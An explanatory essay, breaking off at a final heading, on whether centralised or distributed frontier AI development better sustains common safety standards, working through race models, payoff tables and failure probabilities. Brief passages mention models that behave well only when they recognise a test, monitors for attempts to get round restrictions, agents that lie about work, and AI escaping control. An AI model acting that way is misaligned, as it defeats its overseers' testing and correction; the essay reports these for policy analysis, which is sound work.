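# Centralised and distributed AI development, and the difficulty of keeping common safety standards

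## What centralised and distributed development are, and what a safety standard is

Many competing organisations can develop advanced artificial intelligence, or a single project can do all of the most advanced work. The choice affects prices, military power and who grows rich. It also affects safety, because someone has to decide how much testing a dangerous model needs before anyone uses it, and the answer may depend on how many people make that decision separately. Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2024 essay, *AI centralization and the One Ring*, briefly mentions the usual worry that many developers working separately may struggle to act together on matters as important as "maintaining high safety standards". The rest of the essay is about the dangers of a single project strong enough to dominate everyone else.

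A developer is an organisation that trains advanced AI models, whether a company, a state body or an open project. The frontier is the set of most capable models that exist at a given time. Under centralised development, one project with one chain of command does all the frontier work in a country, an alliance or the world. Under distributed development, several developers build frontier models, and each makes its own decisions.

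Whether development is centralised or distributed depends here on the number of independent decision-makers. Engineers also use "distributed" to describe splitting the training of one model across many machines or sites, which does not change that number. A company that trains a model in four data centres still has one board that decides whether to release it, while two rivals that rent machines in the same building are two developers.

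### From one world project to open release

At the centralised end lies a single project for the whole world. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses such a project as one way for states to move on from a treaty that restricts AI. Its members could divide effort between capabilities and safety research as they saw fit, with no rival about to overtake them. The paper also names the price: states would have to coordinate on a scale perhaps without precedent, and the project, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any single state that had signed. Proposals of this kind usually stay vague. An exception is Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a research note that comes with a draft treaty in plain English. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across roughly the full range of mental work.)

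A less ambitious form of centralisation is one project per country or bloc. The United States and its allies might pool their companies' work, and China might do the same. That would end the rivalry within each bloc but not between blocs.

Further along, a government could license a few companies to build frontier models and forbid the rest. Cotton-Barratt describes a hybrid in which one project trains the most powerful models and then licenses many companies to fine-tune them (train them further for particular uses) and sell access. Customers could choose among many companies, but one body would still decide what the underlying model may do, so the hybrid counts as centralised for frontier safety.

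The next arrangement is a market in which any company with enough money and chips may build what it likes, and the one after that is open release. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Open release increases the number of decision-makers because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the original developer cannot take it back. They usually cannot rebuild the model from scratch, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

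### Who builds frontier models in December 2026

AI development today is distributed, though how widely depends on what is counted. The leading group by raw capability is small and American. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's annual survey, calls the frontier a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on this scale in November, above the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the scale. Meta and Amazon also build large models.

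The best-known Chinese developers near the frontier are Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook models from the other two in October and, on one widely used index, GPT-6 Astra as well. Moonshot then released the model's weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

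It is harder to say how far China as a whole trails the United States. Epoch AI found, in data running to about the end of 2025, that every model at the frontier of its scale since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. Fortune (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index, which relies on people's votes between rival answers, had the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The two measures can both be right, because a model can please users without matching the leader on the hardest tasks.

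The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, has made a broader count. Its economists plot the best quality available at each price, a line they call the AI Economic Frontier. The number of developers on that line rose from 2 to 8 in three years. A cheap model of middling ability can be on the line, so the figure overstates how many organisations could build the most dangerous systems. The OECD also counted the developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding, and found 9 in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026.

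So a safety standard for the frontier might need the consent of three companies, or eight, or several dozen, depending on how far behind the leaders a developer can be and still pose a danger. The group also changes. The OECD found that a developer typically holds its place on the price-and-quality line for only a few months. But computing power is more concentrated than the list of developers suggests. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

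### What a safety standard covers

A safety standard is a rule on what a developer must test, protect or withhold before it trains a model further, lets staff use the model, or releases it. The easiest way to see what such a rule has to cover is to follow a hypothetical model, Heron, through a company.

Halfway through training, engineers test an early copy of Heron and find that, unlike earlier models, it can talk a novice through certain steps in making a pathogen. The company has already named this ability as a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Training may continue only once the security team has protected the weights from theft, because anyone who stole a copy could remove any safeguards the company adds later.

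Then the company wants its own programmers to use Heron. The public cannot use the model yet, but it now has access to the company's systems, so the standard requires a log of its actions, a monitor that flags attempts to get round restrictions, and tests of whether it behaves the same when nobody seems to be watching. Once Heron is released to the public, people with bad intentions can use it too. The standard then also requires filters to block dangerous requests and an outside evaluator (an independent body that tests models or checks a developer's practices) to repeat the company's tests.

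At every stage the standard also needs a stopping condition, which is a result that halts the work until someone has fixed the problem. If Heron fails a test and the schedule stays the same, the company is measuring Heron without holding it to a standard.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list similar duties, including a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project. They count a system as responsibly developed when most people would tolerate its risks, given how severe the harm could be, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. A developer that has barely tested its model fails the second condition, even if the model happens to be safe.

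No single standard of this sort binds every developer. Many large developers publish their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do at each level of danger. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Most such measures were still voluntary when the report came out in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

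### Why two developers may both cut safety when neither wants to

Safety work takes time and money, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. Suppose developers A and B compete for a market worth 100. If both do safety work or both skip it, they are equally fast, and each can expect to earn 50. If only one skips it, that developer reaches customers first and can expect 80, which leaves 20 for the other. But every model built without safety work carries some risk of an accident, which would turn customers and governments against the whole industry. Suppose this risk lowers each developer's expected earnings by 10 for every such model on the market.

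| | B takes care | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| **A cuts safety** | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Cutting raises A's payoff from 50 to 70 if B takes care, and from 10 to 30 if B also cuts. B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore cut and end up with 30 each, although both would have preferred to take care and get 50 each. The table does not include harm to the public.

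Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting. It becomes a race to the bottom when rivals cut safety in turn because each fears losing to whoever cuts first. "Cooperating" here means only taking proper care. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's plain-language summary of the paper, explains that the companies can still compete over everything else.

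The paper gives the general condition. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B taking care. Write *a* for A's payoff when both take care, *b* when only A does, *c* when only B does, and *d* when neither does. Then A does better by taking care if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

With the numbers above, the left side is 10 + 40*p* and the right side is 30 + 40*p*. Cutting is better for A by 20 whatever A believes about B, so trust alone would not change A's choice.

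Askell and colleagues also draw from the formula five factors that could help: more trust that the other side will take care (a higher *p*), a bigger reward for mutual care (a higher *a*), a smaller loss for a developer that takes care alone (a higher *b*), a smaller prize for one that cuts corners alone (a lower *c*), and a worse result when everyone cuts corners (a lower *d*). Suppose a scandal lowers the payoff of a developer that cuts corners alone from 70 to 40, while two that cut corners together escape notice. A now does better by taking care if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so its choice depends heavily on how much it trusts B.

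A fine of 30 on any developer that cuts would go further. A would then get 40 or 0 from cutting and 50 or 10 from taking care, depending on what B does, so A would take care whatever it expected of B. A common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every developer at once, has this effect. Unilateral restraint, where one developer slows down or spends more on safety while the others remain free not to, leaves A 20 worse off in the original table whatever B does.

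Drug companies also profit from speed, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make a drug company pay for more of the harm it does. They expect those pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, regulators struggle to measure it, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Such pressures can also produce a race to the top, in which rivals raise safety in turn because customers, staff or governments reward it.

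The two-by-two table simplifies how developers compete. It assumes that coming first is valuable, but Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. It shows a single round, whereas real developers interact repeatedly and can punish a rival that cheats, which makes cooperation easier. It also gives each side only two options. Real developers take more or less care, and some may cut safety unintentionally because they misjudge a risk.

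### Agreeing a standard and keeping to it

In the table, A and B already know what "taking care" means, but real developers first have to agree on this. Suppose A has cheap, reliable tests for biological danger and B has excellent security. A will want a standard that is strict on testing, and B will want one that is strict on security. Each would rather have the other's version than none, but they could still go a year without signing anything. The obstacle at this stage is bargaining over who bears the cost, rather than the risk of cheating.

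Once A and B have signed, the problem is keeping to the standard. Each again faces the temptation shown in the table, and A also needs a way to check that B ran the tests. Askell and colleagues point out that if an agreement is vague, there is no clear line between a breach and an honest difference of interpretation. They compare two American schemes for industry self-regulation. Observers generally rate the nuclear power industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties.

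A single project must also adopt a standard and keep to it. Its leaders can adopt one without any rival's consent, so the bargaining happens within the organisation. Keeping to the standard is still hard if the people who set it can also waive it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that such a project set clear measures of how hard alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) is proving, so that the project could halt in time if it were not on track.

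### How the question has changed since 2019

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, which addressed an industry of separate companies. Their four strategies were to correct false beliefs about the scope for cooperation, share research problems, open development to more oversight, and reward high standards. But the paper also cites a pledge that points towards fewer developers. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

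In December 2024, Forethought published Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which they labelled a rough research note. They expected that merging Western AGI projects into one would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain separate companies and teams inside one project could still race each other. They were unsure whether a merger would ease or intensify the race with China. Their best guess, held with little confidence, was that centralising would do net harm because it would concentrate power.

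*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, from July 2026, describes the same situation as the payoff table, in which developers want, or claim to want, to slow down and spend far more on safety but cannot because the others would overtake them. They say they want pacing, which means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can catch up. In the single global project that the paper considers, the same people would set both the speed of development and the amount of safety research.

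## How competition between developers takes resources from safety

The payoff table in the previous section gave each developer two options, but a real developer decides how many weeks to spend on tests and how much computing power to give safety research, and it can reduce either slightly. Since 2013, economists and philosophers have built models of these decisions. In most of them, developers take less care as the number of rivals grows. One model gives the opposite result, largely because it makes a different assumption about who is harmed when a developer rushes.

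### A race in which each team chooses how safe to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI, and later work often returns to this model. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions do not affect the risk.

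The temptation to skip precautions depends on the maximum capability, *μ*. A team that drops every precaution gains at most one point, which will rarely change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but often will if they range from 0 to 1.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and finds losing as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

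Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. (In 2013 the authors thought this was close to the truth, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.) All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* to the team, so it expects to gain *ε* × *se*/*μ*. On the other side of the balance is the extra risk of disaster. The team can cause a disaster only if it wins, so that risk costs it *ε* × 1/*n*. In equilibrium no team can do better by changing its choice, so gain and cost are equal:

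*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).

If the result is above 1, the teams take complete precautions. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, teams in a two-team race each choose a safety level of 0.5. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The extra chance of winning, *ε*/*μ*, is the same whether two teams are racing or five. But a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, which becomes less likely as the number of teams, *n*, grows.

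### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team learns its own capability, and if everyone learns everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *e* is 1:

| Teams | Maximum capability *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
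| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes things worse because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, since it can win only by dropping precautions. When all teams have full information, the strongest always wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If the lead is 0.1 and *e* is 1, its safety level is 0.1.

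This result, which would count against having developers publish how capable their models are, assumes that even the slightest lead guarantees a win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which luck also affects who wins. Rivals who discover that they are close still cut corners on safety, but those who discover that they are far apart cut fewer, because a little less safety would hardly change the outcome. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, unless tiny leads decide the race.

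Extra teams do not always raise the danger in the original model either. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the most helpful way to change the number of teams would be to encourage groups to merge.

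They also suggested lowering *e*, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) worked out one way to do so in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gives half its prize to causes that the losers value as highly as their own success, *e* falls by half, and the five teams that chose a safety level of 0.2 would choose 0.4. Bova and colleagues find that a clause signed before any leader has emerged can often bring complete safety and still leave every firm better off. The clause is hard to trust, because a winner rich enough to trigger it might also be powerful enough to ignore it.

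In the model, all the teams choose once, at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that this prevents a developer from watching a rival and responding.

### Racing for something with negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe (which the paper calls "doom") but slows the firm down. In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

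They also find that a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose four firms are racing to build AGI and each is equally likely to win. AGI has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe whoever builds it, in which case each firm would lose 200. Otherwise, the winner gets 100. A firm in the race therefore expects 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 200 = −65. If it drops out while the other three carry on, it expects −80, because the catastrophe would still hit it and it can no longer win. Each firm therefore does better by staying in, even though all four would be better off, with 0 each, if nobody raced.

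Dziuda gave much the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. The authors think this reasoning helps explain why company leaders warn about AI in public while investing billions in it, and why they ask for regulation. A rule that binds the whole industry would spare each firm the choice between −65 and −80.

Giving each firm more computing power or other inputs always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the probability of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm then has enough for safety work as well as capability work. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry and reduce it in a crowded one. Dziuda favours having governments limit the number of competitors and then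 support those that remain.

Consolidation can improve safety in some of the conditions studied, and so can a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed. Adding a competitor usually makes the race more dangerous, but the public project can make it safer because the result is safer if it wins, and its presence encourages the private firms to be more cautious. Development is still distributed, because the firms keep building their own frontier models.

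### What a developer demands in return for one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how large this effect might be. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and those that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

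Waiting has a benefit, because safety research continues in the meantime and every later, more dangerous model meets better defences. It also has a cost, since the world spends longer living with the models it already has. Gan combines the two into the value of a month: how much one further month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk that for small amounts is close to a probability. A developer slows down only if the value of a month is at least as high as a hurdle:

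*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

In the first term, *r* is the discount rate, the share of its payoff's value that a developer loses by receiving it a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25% a month. The term multiplies this rate by the number of developers, *N*, because a developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of its earlier payoff but adds only one *N*th of the hazard that all of them would add by speeding up together. Delay therefore has to be *N* times as good for safety before a developer gains from it. For three developers, the term is 0.75%.

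The second term, *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, is the incentive to win the prize. *κ* measures how much a lead improves a developer's odds against a rival. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies those odds by about 2.5. There are *N* − 1 rivals, here two, and *π* is the prize as a share of everything the industry stands to gain, here one half. The term is therefore 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

So a racing developer rejects any month of delay that would cut the hazard by less than about 8.3%. If a common rule sets one pace for everybody, the prize doesn't affect the choice of pace, because some developer will win it regardless, and all of the hazard counts. The threshold is then *r*, or 0.25%, one thirty-third as high. Setting *N* to 1 in the formula gives the same threshold, so in this model a single project and a well-chosen common rule would slow development equally.

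Gan's calculations come out as follows.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75% in the third row is an assumption. Gan took it, the 18 months and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50% of computing power that racing developers devote to capability research are also assumptions. Gan chose *κ* so that the model would reproduce that 50%. The figures for two, four and five developers come from changing *N* in the fitted model, and nobody has estimated them from the behaviour of real companies.

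The gap is smaller if the assumed risk from a full-speed takeoff is lower. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and a racing developer's hurdle is 7 times the common one instead of 33 times. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes the developers choose 50%, so the calibration fails.

The starting risk also affects how much of the improvement comes from removing the prize for arriving early. When the starting risk is 75%, removing the prize and changing nothing else lowers the risk to 12%, which achieves 91% of the improvement a common rule would. But if each developer first has to count the full hazard that its research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards supplies only 39% of the total improvement. The two effects multiply each other, so there is no single right way to divide the improvement between them.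 Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the improvement when the starting risk is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

Requiring more safety work reduces risk much less when developers are racing than when they keep a common pace. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the racing developers also raise their share for capability research, from 50% to 75%, by taking computing power away from customers. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, whereas with the same safety share and a common pace it would be 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord includes safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Its audits could lower the risk, but each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

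### One careful developer, and a race with no secrets

Gan also asks what a single developer can achieve by slowing down alone. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level a common rule would choose, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, because a further lead is worth less to them when one competitor has almost stopped competing. The risk falls to 57%. A common rule at the same level would have brought it to 6%, so slowing down alone achieves 27% of the possible reduction. A smaller cut achieves a similar share of the reduction possible at its level. If one developer cuts to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

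Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about a company that credibly commits itself to caution, because in their model competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step back by slowing a little if the prize is large compared with what a developer keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. Under Gan's own assumptions, these two tendencies exactly cancel for small steps, and only a large sacrifice changes what rivals do.

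In theory, publishing research has a much bigger effect. Suppose every developer publishes each capability finding immediately, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. No developer can get ahead, so working faster no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research also advances everyone's frontier, so none can treat part of the resulting danger as somebody else's. With both incentives to rush removed, the developers slow to the pace that a common rule would set, without anyone imposing it.

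This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information was dangerous, but rivals share different things in the two models. In Armstrong's model, teams learn who is ahead, and those that are behind or nearly level have a reason to take risks. In Gan's model, teams receive the discovery itself, so nobody is ahead.

Real openness falls well short of full publication. A developer that publishes after three months has a three-month lead, and one that keeps some of its research private can still use that research to race. Releasing a model's weights is not full publication either, since developers usually keep back part of the training recipe. Gan does not consider that foreign rivals could read everything too. Gan also assumes the catastrophe is an AI that escapes its developer's control, and leaves out criminals who might use the published findings.

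### The model in which two rivals are the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), published a year before Polborn's joint paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, presents a model that suggests the opposite conclusion. Here too, developers gain an advantage by taking risks. Each decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but if any developer crosses a hidden threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The physicists of the Manhattan Project faced a similar question when they wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere.

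No developer in this model has a reason to be more careful than its most reckless competitor. A more cautious developer can loosen its restrictions to its rival's level without adding to the danger, and doing so improves its chance of winning. All the developers therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the developer that most wants to win.

So far this is as bleak as the other models. But adding competitors beyond two makes everyone more careful. In Polborn's worked example the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, and the probability of catastrophe is

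1 / [1 + *N*²/(*N* − 1) × (1 + *π*/*N*)/(*απ*)].

Here *π* is the value of winning compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and *α* is how strongly the contest favours the strongest technology. If *π* is 0.1, a catastrophe would be ten times as bad for a developer as winning would be good. With *π* at 0.1 and *α* at 3, the formula gives a risk of 6.7% with two developers, 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five. If *α* is 30, so that a small advantage is nearly decisive, the figures are 42%, 39% and 32%. A single developer has no competitor, so it would stay at the safe level.

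These are the best outcomes the players can reach, but worse ones are possible. Everyone dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, because a developer that kept restrictions alone would fall behind without making anyone safer. If *α* is high enough, this is the only equilibrium.

The result differs from the others largely because of how much harm a developer expects from its own haste. Under Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, so its share of the harm is 1/*n*. In Gan's main version, each developer's haste adds one *N*th of a fixed total danger. In both models, the harm a developer expects from its own haste therefore falls as the number of developers grows. In Polborn's model, when all developers are at the same level and one goes further, that developer causes all of the extra risk and stands to suffer the entire catastrophe,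 however many others are in the race. The temptation to go further also shrinks as the field grows, because a small advantage is less likely to make the difference between winning and losing in a field of five than in a smaller one.

Gan's model behaves similarly if each developer adds a fixed amount of danger instead of taking a share of a fixed total, a variation Gan tested as a check. The first term of the hurdle then stops growing with *N*, and the pull of the prize is strongest with three developers and weakens after that. With four or five developers, each may go a little slower. Total risk still rose with each added developer, from one to five, in every case Gan calculated, because each newcomer added a source of danger.

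Polborn's model does not include that last effect. It assumes that every version of the technology shares the same hidden threshold, so five developers at a given level are as dangerous as one. This may be reasonable for a question of physics, such as whether the atmosphere will ignite. It seems less suitable for AI companies, which could each make their own mistakes in training or security. Polborn also assumes that adding developers does not change how much the keenest one wants to win. In practice, each new developer might be the keenest, and the others would then reduce their own safety efforts to keep up.

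The models differ on whether mergers would make a race safer. In Polborn's model, going from five developers to two would increase the danger, and only going to one would remove it. In Gan's model, going from five to two would lower the risk from 81% to 53%. The results on small leads are more consistent. In the models of Armstrong, Emery, Gan and Polborn, a race generally becomes more dangerous as a slight advantage counts for more. Halving *κ* in Gan's model lowers the risk with three developers from 75% to 49%, a larger reduction than removing one of the three would bring.

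### Letting a rival go first

Developers also learn by watching each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can release their AI now or later, without knowing whether it is safe. A firm that waits can run informative but imperfect tests. Releasing the system wins the firm a larger share of the market and shows everyone for certain whether that system is safe. The two systems are likely to share the same flaws because companies build their models in similar ways.

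The firms' decisions depend on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. When the risk is fairly low, both may release early, although their combined profits would be higher if they waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and a large first-mover advantage makes it more likely. When the risk is higher, each firm would rather let the other release first and learn from the result, so fewer firms release early than would maximise their joint profits. When the risk is higher still, neither releases early, and competition makes no difference.

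Similarity between the firms' systems can make them more or less likely to race. Each firm can learn more from its rival's experience, which is a reason to wait. But if one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits is likely to face a successful competitor with a head start. Choi and colleagues find that, overall, similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely. Sometimes the firms race only because each expects the other to, and both would wait if they expected each other to wait.

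Waiting for a rival's results is useful only if the world can recover from any harm the rival's system causes. In this model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent further harm. A developer cannot withdraw a system once its weights are public, and nobody could undo a catastrophe of the kind that Polborn or Gan has in mind. The model therefore fits a faulty medical assistant better than an AI that has escaped control.

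It also shows that a firm without competitors may release too early. The firm compares its profit with the part of the damage it would have to pay for, while society compares the total benefit with the total damage. The two comparisons agree only if the ratio of the harm that falls on others to the firm's liability equals the ratio of the customers' benefit to the firm's profit. If a firm is liable for a tenth of the damage, other people bear nine times as much as it does, so its choice would match society's only if its customers gained nine times as much as it earned.

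### When competition could make AI safer

The argument for a race to the top is that safety can win customers, whereas all the models so far assume that it slows a developer down and earns it nothing from them. A company that buys an AI agent is the first to suffer if the agent lies about its work, ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files, so it has good reason to pay more for one that does not. If buyers can tell the difference, the developer with the best-behaved model gains customers, and its rivals have to improve or lose business.

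In the previous section's payoff table, a careful developer facing a careless one got 20 of a market worth 100. That share would grow if customers recognised the careful product and preferred it. Once it passed 40, each developer would do better by taking care whatever the other did, and the race to the bottom would end. The careful developer's sales would only have to slightly more than double, so some buyers could stay with the careless one.

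Competition can encourage safety only if buyers can tell how safe a model is and value that safety. The harm from an unsafe model must also fall on its buyers, because they have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that competition to release new models has already given companies a strong reason to build better alignment tools. One such tool, Petri, automatically runs a model through long, realistic scenarios designed to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery, and another AI model scores the results. Misalignment as measured by Petri fell substantially during 2025, while models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that the company now had a measure it could steadily improve against.

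The evidence supports part of the argument, since automated audits make some aspects of safety visible, which looked like the hardest condition to meet. It is less clear that customers caused the improvement. Leike attributes it to researchers having something to measure, which might have helped them just as much without competitors. Rinehart also names an exception, xAI, which sold into the same market but did not follow the trend. He accepts that the progress may not last when models become much more capable.

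However, delay usually puts a developer at a disadvantage, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also stresses. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms appear late or are hard to trace, and that there is little evidence so far on how well the leading developers' voluntary measures work over the long run.

Competition may strengthen some parts of a safety standard and weaken others. Customers notice when a coding agent hides its mistakes and can switch to another, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the problem. But customers get almost nothing from the months a developer spends protecting its weights from theft or testing whether a novice could use the model to make a pathogen. Competition gives developers the least reason to do this work, and skipping it saves them the most time.

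## Why more developers make it likelier that one falls below the standard

Adding developers can increase the danger even if none of them cares about getting ahead. Suppose every developer sincerely tries to meet the same safety standard. Each could still misread a test result, have its model weights stolen or make a mistake in the software that monitors its models. If one such failure could harm everyone, public safety depends on the worst-performing developer, and a larger group is more likely to include one that falls below the standard.

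Let *p* be the probability that a developer falls below the standard in a given year, and *n* the number of developers. If their failures are independent, all of them meet the standard with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one fails is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of falling below the standard, the chance that at least one does is 26% for six developers and 64% for twenty. To keep the group's risk at 5%, each of six developers would have to lower its own risk to about 0.9%, and each of twenty to about 0.26%.

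A developer can fall below the standard without hurting anyone. If one failure in ten caused serious harm, the yearly probability of such harm would be about 3% with six developers and nearly 10% with twenty.

Developers also differ in how likely they are to fail. Suppose five have a 1% chance of failing and a sixth has a 30% chance. The probability that at least one fails is then 33%. Eliminating the risk from the first five would lower it only to 30%, whereas bringing the sixth to their level would lower it to 6%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from improving the riskiest developer, which is also the least likely to have signed a safety agreement.

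### When developers fail together

Failures at different developers are correlated because developers hire from the same pool of researchers, build their models in similar ways, and may rely on the same tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Models that behave well only when they recognise a test could mislead every developer that uses similar tests.

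Suppose each developer's risk is still 5%, but half of it comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty test that everyone uses. There is then a 2.5% chance that all of them fail at once, and each also has about a 2.6% chance of failing on its own.

| Developers | All failures independent | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 26% | 17% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 5% |

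When developers share weaknesses, the simple formula overstates how much having more of them raises the risk that at least one fails. But shared weaknesses also make it much more likely that all of them fail, leaving nobody with a sound model. If six developers fail independently, the chance that all six fail in the same year is one in 64 million. If half their risk is shared, the chance is about one in 40. If careful developers could contain the damage from a careless one, that is a reason to prefer developers with different weaknesses.

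### The most optimistic developer decides

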